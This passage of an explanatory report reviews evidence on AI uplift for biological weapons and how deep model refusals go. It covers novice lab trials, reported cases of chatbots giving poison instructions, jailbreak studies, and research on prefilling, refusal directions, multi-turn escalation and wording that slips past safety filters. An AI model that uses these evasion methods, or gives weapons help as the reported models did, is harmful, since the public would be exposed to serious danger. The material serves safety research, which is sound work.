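The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days earlier. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Across all the tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so there may have been no benefit.

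The trial was too small for its main question because far fewer people finished than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Five people in the internet group succeeded, so about 13 of the 77 people with models would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant on the usual one-sided test. The trial would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate.

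Nor did the trial test safeguards, since the models ran without safety classifiers. A novice using the ordinary products might have had less help.

### Why both results can be right

The studies' results probably differ because of the tasks rather than the models, which were about the same age and came from the same three companies. A novice can copy a model's answer to a written question, but in a laboratory must carry out the answer by hand and notice when something has gone wrong. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show technique.

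The models also made mistakes that a beginner could not catch. In the DNA task, they often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. People with access to the models asked for their first materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Using the models more did not predict success in the cell task.

Low statistical power is only part of the explanation. The top of the trial's plausible range is a 2.6-fold improvement, well below the 3.5-fold rise in accuracy on written tasks, so the models probably helped less in the laboratory. Both studies used models from mid-2025, and newer models could change this.

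### The dialogues at RAND

Biologists often argue that written instructions are not enough to make a biological weapon because much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and cannot easily put it into words. Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute this in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work to build a bomb, and argue that words can describe more of what makes such projects succeed than the designers of safety tests assume.

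They then held their own conversations with three 2024 models, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report that the models gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and conclude that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

The main objection is that the dialogues had no control group of people attempting the same task from papers and web searches, so it is unclear how much the models added. Brent and McKelvey also chose the questions and judged the answers, so the dialogues are evidence of what the models could write but don't establish what a novice could do with the answers. A beginner might have asked worse questions and missed errors.

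The laboratory trial partly supports Hong and colleagues' argument about tacit skill. They had expected beginners to find it hard to keep cells alive because the skill has to be learned by practice, but more than half of the people without models managed it. However, very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, so much of the difficulty remained after eight weeks with models and instructional videos.

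### Hundreds of ChatGPT users

Controlled studies recruit people who have no wish to cause harm. Outside such studies, hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 (summarised in Pearl, 2026). OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions concerned poisons. Biology and terrorism experts who reviewed the conversations judged some of the answers highly accurate. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities, although it says it refers credible dangers to the police.

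According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, some users got step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because that would block health researchers.

Kim Hee-won's *AI's Chilling Kindness* (2026), a Korean-language article in the newspaper *Segye Ilbo*, describes a user who asked ChatGPT early in 2026 how to make a banned poison and said it was for killing their parents. ChatGPT gave detailed instructions, and the user seems not to have needed to press for them. If the account is complete, this was a plain request with a stated intention to kill, the kind that refusal training should catch most easily.

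It isn't clear how many of the other users rephrased their questions or kept asking. The story also omits the total number of such requests, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it. ChatGPT may have refused thousands of similar questions. The expert reviews don't show that anyone could have carried out the instructions. The laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt it, though making a poison may be simpler than the trial's tasks.

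### Working scientists on Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people with much more training than novices used Claude in ways that could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic says they were working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm.

Some news coverage, such as ABC7 Chicago's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), described the activity as blocked. Anthropic mostly says "disrupted", as does *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). In these cases, "disrupted" means that the company found the activity and banned the accounts, sometimes after Claude had helped for weeks, while the classifier stopped much less.

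| Work | What the classifier did |
|---|---|
| Grant application to alter a mosquito-borne virus | Blocked the requests |
| Planning of bird flu experiments | Blocked them on stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones |
| Grant application on poxviruses | Let Opus 5 draft the whole application, in about an hour |
| Collection and redesign of animal venoms | Mostly let the work through |
| Redesign of several toxins | Mostly let the work through |

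By Anthropic's account, none of the five cases depended on talking Claude out of a refusal. In the first, a reseller gave the scientists access from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and its software sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. The operator was banned but returned within days. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude for ordinary research help, which Anthropic judges was mostly clerical because the models were weak.

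In the venom and toxin cases, the classifier worked as Anthropic had designed it. It was meant to keep novices from making known weapons, not to judge specialists' work on new compounds that could become medicines. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably infer intent in such work, and that the company needs to know more about its users. This seems right for specialists, although a state institute can provide its staff with impressive credentials.

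Anthropic chose the five cases because they were notable, so they are not a representative sample of misuse. It separately checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Moonshot's Kimi models

In *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*, Vallance (2026) reported for the BBC that Mindgard, an AI security testing company, had deliberately jailbroken two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. After Mindgard's testers gave them a series of complex instructions, the models explained how to make biological weapons. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said the jailbroken models would discuss any topic and even suggest other harmful ones. Moonshot started an internal review and said it was discussing the findings with Mindgard.

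The testers were professionals using multi-turn pressure, as in Cisco's biology tests of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The BBC story does not report how many attempts or hours the work took, or assess whether the answers were correct. Mindgard sells security testing, so it has a commercial interest in publicising weaknesses.

### The jailbreak tax

An answer that looks forbidden can still be wrong, and the jailbreak itself can make it worse. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) call this loss the "jailbreak tax" in their paper *The Jailbreak Tax*. To measure it without weapons questions, they trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and then jailbroke them. The tax is the share of accuracy that disappears:

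jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Suppose an assistant gets 90 of 100 sums right. Its developer then trains it to refuse sums, and an attacker gets it to answer 80 of them, 60 correctly. The attack success rate is 80%, but the accuracy of the answers is 60/80 = 75%. The tax, or relative loss of accuracy, is (0.90 − 0.75) / 0.90, about 17%, which the attack success rate doesn't measure.

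Nikolić and colleagues tried eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions. All eight got past the refusals on maths, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. The jailbreaks were automated or fixed, so the study did not measure how much accuracy falls when a skilled person adapts to the model's replies. Gradual escalation might reduce accuracy less than other attacks because the questions and answers stay in ordinary language, but this is a guess.

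The tax is highest when an attack makes the model's task harder, for example by disguising the question or the answer. By the same formula, the two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Claude Opus 4 reduced its accuracy by 56% and 34%, whereas AISI's best universal jailbreaks reduced accuracy very little. A developer therefore can't rely on the tax to make answers obtained through a jailbreak useless.

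The jailbreak tax, the loss of accuracy that a jailbreak can cause, also doesn't apply to people who get answers without one. The ChatGPT user who openly asked for a poison and the novices whose models answered them directly got answers as accurate as those models normally give.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues suggest deliberately giving plausible but misleading answers. They argue that these often deter a determined user better than a refusal, which prompts the user to look elsewhere. Their study did not compare the two approaches. With dual-use questions, misleading answers could do serious harm, because an honest researcher who asked the same question would get the same false answer, with no refusal to show that anything was wrong.

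## What the cases share, and what they show about the depth of refusals

The tests in the previous sections differ in almost everything that affects a success rate. The table lists one main test from each of the seven cases.

| Case | Target | Attacker | Turns | Time allowed | Biology tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual escalation, 2024 | Seven chat models | Microsoft researchers, by hand | Several | Four attempts per task | Not by hand | 69 of 70 pairs of task and model |
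| Refusal defences, 2024 | Llama 3 8B with four defences | Experienced testers | No limit | 30 minutes each, up to three people per request | Only mixed with chemistry and drugs | 51.7% to 87.9% of requests |
| Unlearning, 2024 | Llama 3 8B treated with RMU | Testers without biology training | No limit | 240 hours in total | Yes, 43 questions | About half of the questions |
| Conversational programs, 2026 | 15 closed models without product filters | Cisco, presumably with programs | Several | Not reported | No separate rate | 7.9% to 88.3% of attacks |
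| Classifier safeguards, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with filters | 339 members of the public | Not reported | One week | No, chemical weapons | Four people passed all eight levels |
| Timed expert tests, 2025 | Two unnamed systems | UK AI Security Institute | Not reported | Until success | Yes | 10 minutes and over seven hours |
| Novices, 2026 | Several mid-2025 models | Biology beginners | Free use | 1.5 to 13 hours, depending on the task | Yes | 18% of answers correct, against 5% with the internet only |

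The last column cannot rank the targets, because almost every row counts something different. Two patterns still run through the cases.

Attackers who could adapt nearly always did better than fixed tests. People did far better against circuit breakers than Scale AI's six attack programs, and a program that later adapted its attacks to that defence succeeded on every request. Anthropic's improved filters stopped nearly all automated attacks, but four members of the public later passed every level. OpenAI judged that its monitor would have stopped nearly all of the contest attacks on GPT-5 that it reviewed, but the UK institute found an attack that got past every layer. Amazon's Nova models are the exception, probably because Cisco's single prompts were the stronger attacks.

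Single-message scores also misranked systems. CYGNET looked stronger than circuit breakers on automated tests, but people got past it more often. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 looked about equal on single prompts but not in conversation. In both pairs, the single-message scores were in single digits, which left little room for the two systems to differ.

The cases that differ in subject also differ in the safeguards the attackers faced. Scale AI and Cisco attacked models without filters, mostly on mixed lists of harms, while Anthropic and the UK institute tested systems with layers of protection against chemical or biological misuse. No study had the same people attack the same safeguards on both biology and general harms. The closest comparison is the institute's work on one model, where biological requests took far longer than other harmful ones. The company had probably put its extra protection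 on biology, so this difference is weak evidence that biology itself is harder to extract.

### Four meanings of "shallow"

Refusal depth is how far a refusal holds when the wording, the length of the conversation or the attacker's effort changes. Researchers who call refusals shallow can mean quite different weaknesses, and a defence may be strong against one and useless against another. Four questions separate them:

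- Depth in the answer: can the model still stop after it has begun a forbidden answer?
- Depth in the conversation: does the refusal survive a slow approach?
- Depth in meaning: does the defence react to what someone wants, or to the words they use?
- Depth in knowledge: is the material absent from the model, or only withheld?

### Depth in the answer

The best-known evidence that refusals are shallow concerns the first few words of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base versions, which had no safety training. Given 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama model began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but that share fell to 2.1% when the researchers made each reply begin with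 "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had learned from ordinary writing that text opening with an apology rarely goes on to help. A model can therefore pass a safety test even if safety training changed little more than the opening of its replies.

To check whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues measured how far the two versions' predictions differed at each position in a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

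KL = Σ p log(p / q)

Here p is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to a possible next token, q is the base model's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose the bookshop assistant can only write "Sorry" or something else. If training raises the chance of "Sorry" from 10% to 99% at the first word, the divergence there is about 2.2. If training raises it from 10% to only 12% at the thirtieth word, the divergence is about 0.002. Qi and colleagues found this kind of pattern in both families of models, with large differences in the first few tokens and much smaller ones later.

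The weakness arises because the chance of a whole forbidden answer is the chance of its first words times the chance of the rest, given those first words. If training cuts the first number from 0.9 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, forbidden answers fall from 81% to 0.09% in an ordinary test. But an attacker who gets the first words still has a 90% chance of getting the rest. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and 57.0% of the time with 40 tokens.

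They then retrained the model on ordinary requests and 256 examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer. The two rates dropped to 2.8% and 4.5%. The success rate of an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request also fell, from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model's general helpfulness hardly changed.

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, the paper that introduced DERTA, compared it with Qi and colleagues' older method on Llama 3 70B. Both methods train models to refuse late in an answer. One attack succeeded 25.0% of the time against the model trained with the older method and 4.0% of the time against the one trained with DERTA. But when Li and colleagues at Scale AI had people attack a smaller model trained with DERTA, it did worse than all three of the other defences.

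Qi and colleagues claimed only that deeper training helps against some common attacks, so that result doesn't refute them. It does show that training refusals deeper into the answer is not enough, although this version of DERTA was also weak against automated attacks.

Newer training suppresses unsafe text further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured this suppression at each token position. Between tokens 20 and 100, its method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO training, on average across three models. The models were also better at resisting attacks that write the start of the reply. Measuring suppression by position covers one answer at a time, so it cannot show how a model would fare over ten turns with a person.

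### A signal for refusing and a signal for harm

Work on the inside of models helps to explain why a refusal can fail even when the model has the information it needs to refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights. For each model, they averaged the internal representations of 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

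refusal direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

If the averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), the direction would be (4, 0), and only the first number would matter. A real model has thousands of numbers and many places to measure them, so the researchers tried many candidate directions and kept the one that best controlled refusal.

Preventing a model from representing that direction largely stopped it refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These experiments changed the mechanism itself, so they are stronger evidence than a correlation. But they require access to the model's internals and don't show that a person in a chat window can do the same.

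Later work complicates the idea that a single direction controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 sets of requests that models decline or should question, including hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond a model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical, and some were nearly at right angles. Yet pushing a model along any of them had almost the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on requests that models decline for reasons other than safety. Arditi and colleagues' result therefore holds up fairly well for harmful requests but doesn't explain all refusals. *The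 Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) also cites work that found several independent directions for refusal.

None of this establishes that the refusal direction represents harm, and Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that it mostly doesn't. They found information about harm at the last token of the user's instruction, and information about whether the model would refuse at the end of the input, after the formatting that follows the instruction.

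To separate the harm signal from the refusal signal, they added a question to each harmless instruction, asking whether the instruction could cause harm. Pushing the model along the harm direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although the same push makes a model decline an ordinary request. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal without much change in the harm signal, and retraining a model to accept harmful instructions also left the harm signal nearly intact.

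A reader of the researchers' LessWrong summary, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, reasonably objected that "No" in that test is an answer to the question, not a refusal. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is a functional name, and that the direction may work in a shallow way by producing the words models use to refuse. If they are right, this strengthens the case that refusal is partly a habit of wording.

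Two papers from 2026 found the same separation between representing harm and refusing. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), writing the start of Qwen2.5-7B's reply for it cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 24%, but a probe of the model's internal representations could still separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly. *HARC* (2026) found that the harm and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and it proposes training that ties them together. The findings suggest that such training could be a repair, though a probe's success shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

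*Any-Depth Alignment* found that the signal for harm grew stronger as a harmful answer got longer, but it was clear only at the special tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn and much weaker in the answer's ordinary words. The paper's defence therefore inserts those tokens at intervals and checks for the signal there.

### Depth in the conversation

Most of the cases show that a gradual approach overcomes refusals, at least in 2024 models. In the survey by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, gradual escalation worked far better than rephrasing a refused request. Newer models resist better, but *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) found the same weakness in all three models it tested. A program played a user who followed a plan and based each question on the model's earlier replies. Models that had looked robust when given the whole aim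 in one message complied much more when the program spread it over several turns.

A firm first refusal may not help much either. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) studied conversations in which users clarified what they wanted after the model's first reply. Models that refused outright at the start ended with about the same harmfulness scores as models that had partly complied. But the paper's regression also found that a safer first reply predicted a safer conversation overall. Both results may hold if a refusal keeps the early turns safe but protects less as the conversation continues.

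Whether the model loses track of the harm is still in dispute, because the internal measurements by Bullwinkel and colleagues and by Husieva and Alvarez support opposite conclusions. The studies also disagree about the effect of pasting a whole conversation into one message, which barely changed Bullwinkel and colleagues' readings but generally made the harm harder to detect in Husieva and Alvarez's. The most likely explanation is that the studies took readings from different places, the model's answer in one and the end of the user's message in the other.

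Husieva and Alvarez also found that the direction separating harmful from harmless conversations depended on the attack. Crescendo and a second program, ActorAttack, produced fairly similar directions, but X-Teaming's were nearly unrelated to both. A detector built from one style of conversation usually did worse on another. Training on recorded escalations may therefore protect mainly against similar attacks. Developers also have reason to keep testing with people, who can invent a new style halfway through a conversation.

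A filter that reads the whole exchange, such as Anthropic's, can provide some of the depth that the model's refusals lack, but it protects only within a single conversation.

### Depth in meaning

A slow approach usually changes the wording of the request as well as the length of the conversation. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) studied wording alone by using single messages. He took 647 harmful requests from three public lists and prepared blunt, direct and indirect versions of each. With the bookshop assistant, a blunt version might be "Tell me the murderer's name", and an indirect one might be "I wonder how things turn out for the gardener." Models and human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same.

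Google's Gemma 4 31B received each version of each request eight times. It complied at least once with 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. A softer request might also be a milder one that the model is right to answer, so Karne had the answers graded against the original request. For 297 of the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt but answered in a softer form, two automated graders both found at least one harmful answer.

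Filters missed many of the same requests. Karne set each filter to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless messages. Four text classifiers let through between 153 and 321 of those 344 requests, and three detectors that read Gemma's internal representations let through between 259 and 270. Karne also paired filters, blocking a message if either one flagged it, but no pair beat the best single filter at the same 1% false-alarm rate. If two layers share a blind spot, multiplying their separate failure rates overestimates their joint protection.

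The internal measurements help to explain the overlap. Gemma's harm signal was 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations for the requests it answered and 3.1 to 4.9 for those it refused. Softer wording lowered the signal even though the intent was the same. Karne then shifted the internal state of Qwen3Guard, one of the text classifiers, along the direction that separates blunt from indirect wording, without changing the text. The classifier then flagged 100% of the answered indirect requests, up from 26%. About half of the effect remained when he removed the part of that direction associated with harm, so the classifier was partly reacting to bluntness itself.

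These results limit what one can conclude from Zhao and colleagues, who proposed Latent Guard, a detector that uses the model's own harm signal. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of requests that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for a dedicated filter. Karne's version caught only 24% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Attacks seem to work in at least two ways. Some leave the harm signal strong but prevent it from leading to a refusal, as when the attacker writes the start of the reply. Others also weaken the harm signal, so a detector built on it fails too.

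One of Scale AI's testers had noticed something similar from the outside, and thought circuit breakers, like the RMU model, reacted to certain terms. Such a defence can block harmless questions that contain those terms and miss harmful ones that don't.

Karne improved detection by training Qwen3Guard on all three versions of each request, which raised the share of answered requests it caught from 24% to 98%. Training on the same data without the extra versions raised it to 42%. The first attempt caused more false alarms on harmless text. A later version of the classifier with fewer false alarms caught 89%, and the improvement carried over to lists it had not seen.

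Requests are much harder to label in biology. Karne could mark an indirect request as harmful because he knew which blunt request it came from. A developer who receives an indirectly worded question about a virus has no blunt version to trace it to, and the person asking may be a student. The wording is often the only evidence of intent in the conversation. A classifier trained to ignore the wording would have to rely on the information itself, and would then block researchers along with everyone else. This problem partly explains Anthropic's difficulty with Fable 5, whose filters at first blocked almost all biology.

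Another approach is to train a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, in the hope that it will apply the reasoning to unfamiliar wording. OpenAI used this method, called deliberative alignment, for its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) reported a small test by a security firm in which combining known attacks got forbidden content in five of seven categories, compared with one for a single technique. Seven categories are too few to show how well the reasoning generalises. That would need a test like Scale AI's, with the same people attacking models trained with and without the rules.

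### Depth in knowledge

A model that withholds hazardous knowledge and one that lacks it can look alike in a chat. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, distinguished the two by giving Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B the 3,668 public WMDP questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in two forms. One was the usual multiple-choice test. The other had no answer options, and the models replied to each question in their own words eight or ten times.

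The models refused many of the open-ended questions, Llama far more often than Qwen. They almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even of questions Llama had usually refused in open-ended form. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same whether or not they had refused the open-ended version, so refusal hid the knowledge without reducing it.

On Llama, the multiple-choice form also left the refusal signal weak. For questions the model usually refused, the cosine similarity to the refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12 in the open form and 0.035 in the multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 of harmless text. Disabling ten of the components that push the model towards answering with a letter raised the probability of a refusal's opening word only from under 1% to about 5%. The evidence from Qwen was weaker throughout.

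A high WMDP score on an ordinary model doesn't indicate whether the model would refuse in a chat, and a low score after unlearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

Leaving the material out of the training data is the deepest method in these cases, but it doesn't help once a user supplies the material.

### Are refusals only a surface habit?

People have interpreted the gap between automated and human results in three main ways. The first is that safety training teaches a manner of speaking, which a skilled person can talk the model out of. Qi and colleagues provide the best support for this. Six small training updates on harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the changes were largest in the first few tokens. When they kept the first five tokens close to the original during a full round of such retraining, the rate reached only 4.6%, compared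 with 88.9% without the constraint. Much of the model's safety therefore depended on the first few words of its answers. The single refusal direction and Karne's results on wording also support this interpretation.

The four refusal defences are evidence against this reading as a full explanation. They change the model's internal workings or let it refuse late in an answer, so they should have closed most of the gap if habits of wording were the whole problem. People still succeeded on more than half of the requests against each defence. A supporter could reply that the defences were shallow in another sense, because nobody had trained them for conversation. That is probably true, but the explanation then covers so many weaknesses that a developer can no longer use it to decide what to fix.

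### How much do weak tests explain?

The second reading is that the automated tests were at fault. If most of them send one message, use standard settings and stop early, a wide gap between human and automated results reflects the programs' limits more than human skill. The evidence for this is strong in the case of circuit breakers. An automated version of Crescendo did about as well against them as the human testers, and people could not have improved on the result of the program that adapted to the defence. The lack of multi-turn testing therefore explains a good part of the surprise in 2024.

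Better tests would have revealed the weakness in those defences earlier without making the defences stronger. The reading also predicts that a demanding enough test should leave little for experts to find, and the classifier case is evidence against that. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's two-stage filters in a large bounty, but expert red teamers outside the bounty found some. Their test was stronger than the bounty, which was already strong, and nobody knows how many more weaknesses even stronger tests would reveal.

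### Does the attacker's cost matter more than depth?

On the third reading, every refusal fails eventually, and what matters is how much effort the attacker needs. The UK institute's results fit this reading best, since its experts always succeeded and the useful difference between systems was how long they took. Much of the difficulty can also come from outside the model, because filters, account bans and quick repairs make an attack harder even if the refusal itself is no deeper than before. By this standard, a shallow refusal in a well-monitored product may protect better than a deep refusal in an unmonitored one.

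The time needed to get past a safeguard protects only if each attacker has to spend it. If one expert spends 30 hours on a method and shares it with 1,000 people, that is less than two minutes each. An average for experts can also hide people who succeed with almost no effort. The ChatGPT user who asked openly how to make a poison apparently got instructions without any special effort, which counts against relying on expert hours. Even a refusal that experts can get past protects against people who would give up at the first one.

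The laboratory trial partly supports this reading, because it shows that getting an answer is only part of the effort. An estimate that stops at the jailbreak leaves out the work of using the answer. That work may add less for trained scientists, who already have many of the skills that the novices lacked.

For models that people can download, the depth of a safeguard is largely the same as the effort needed to defeat it, because only the model itself can make an attack harder. Filtering the training data increased that effort far more than unlearning did.
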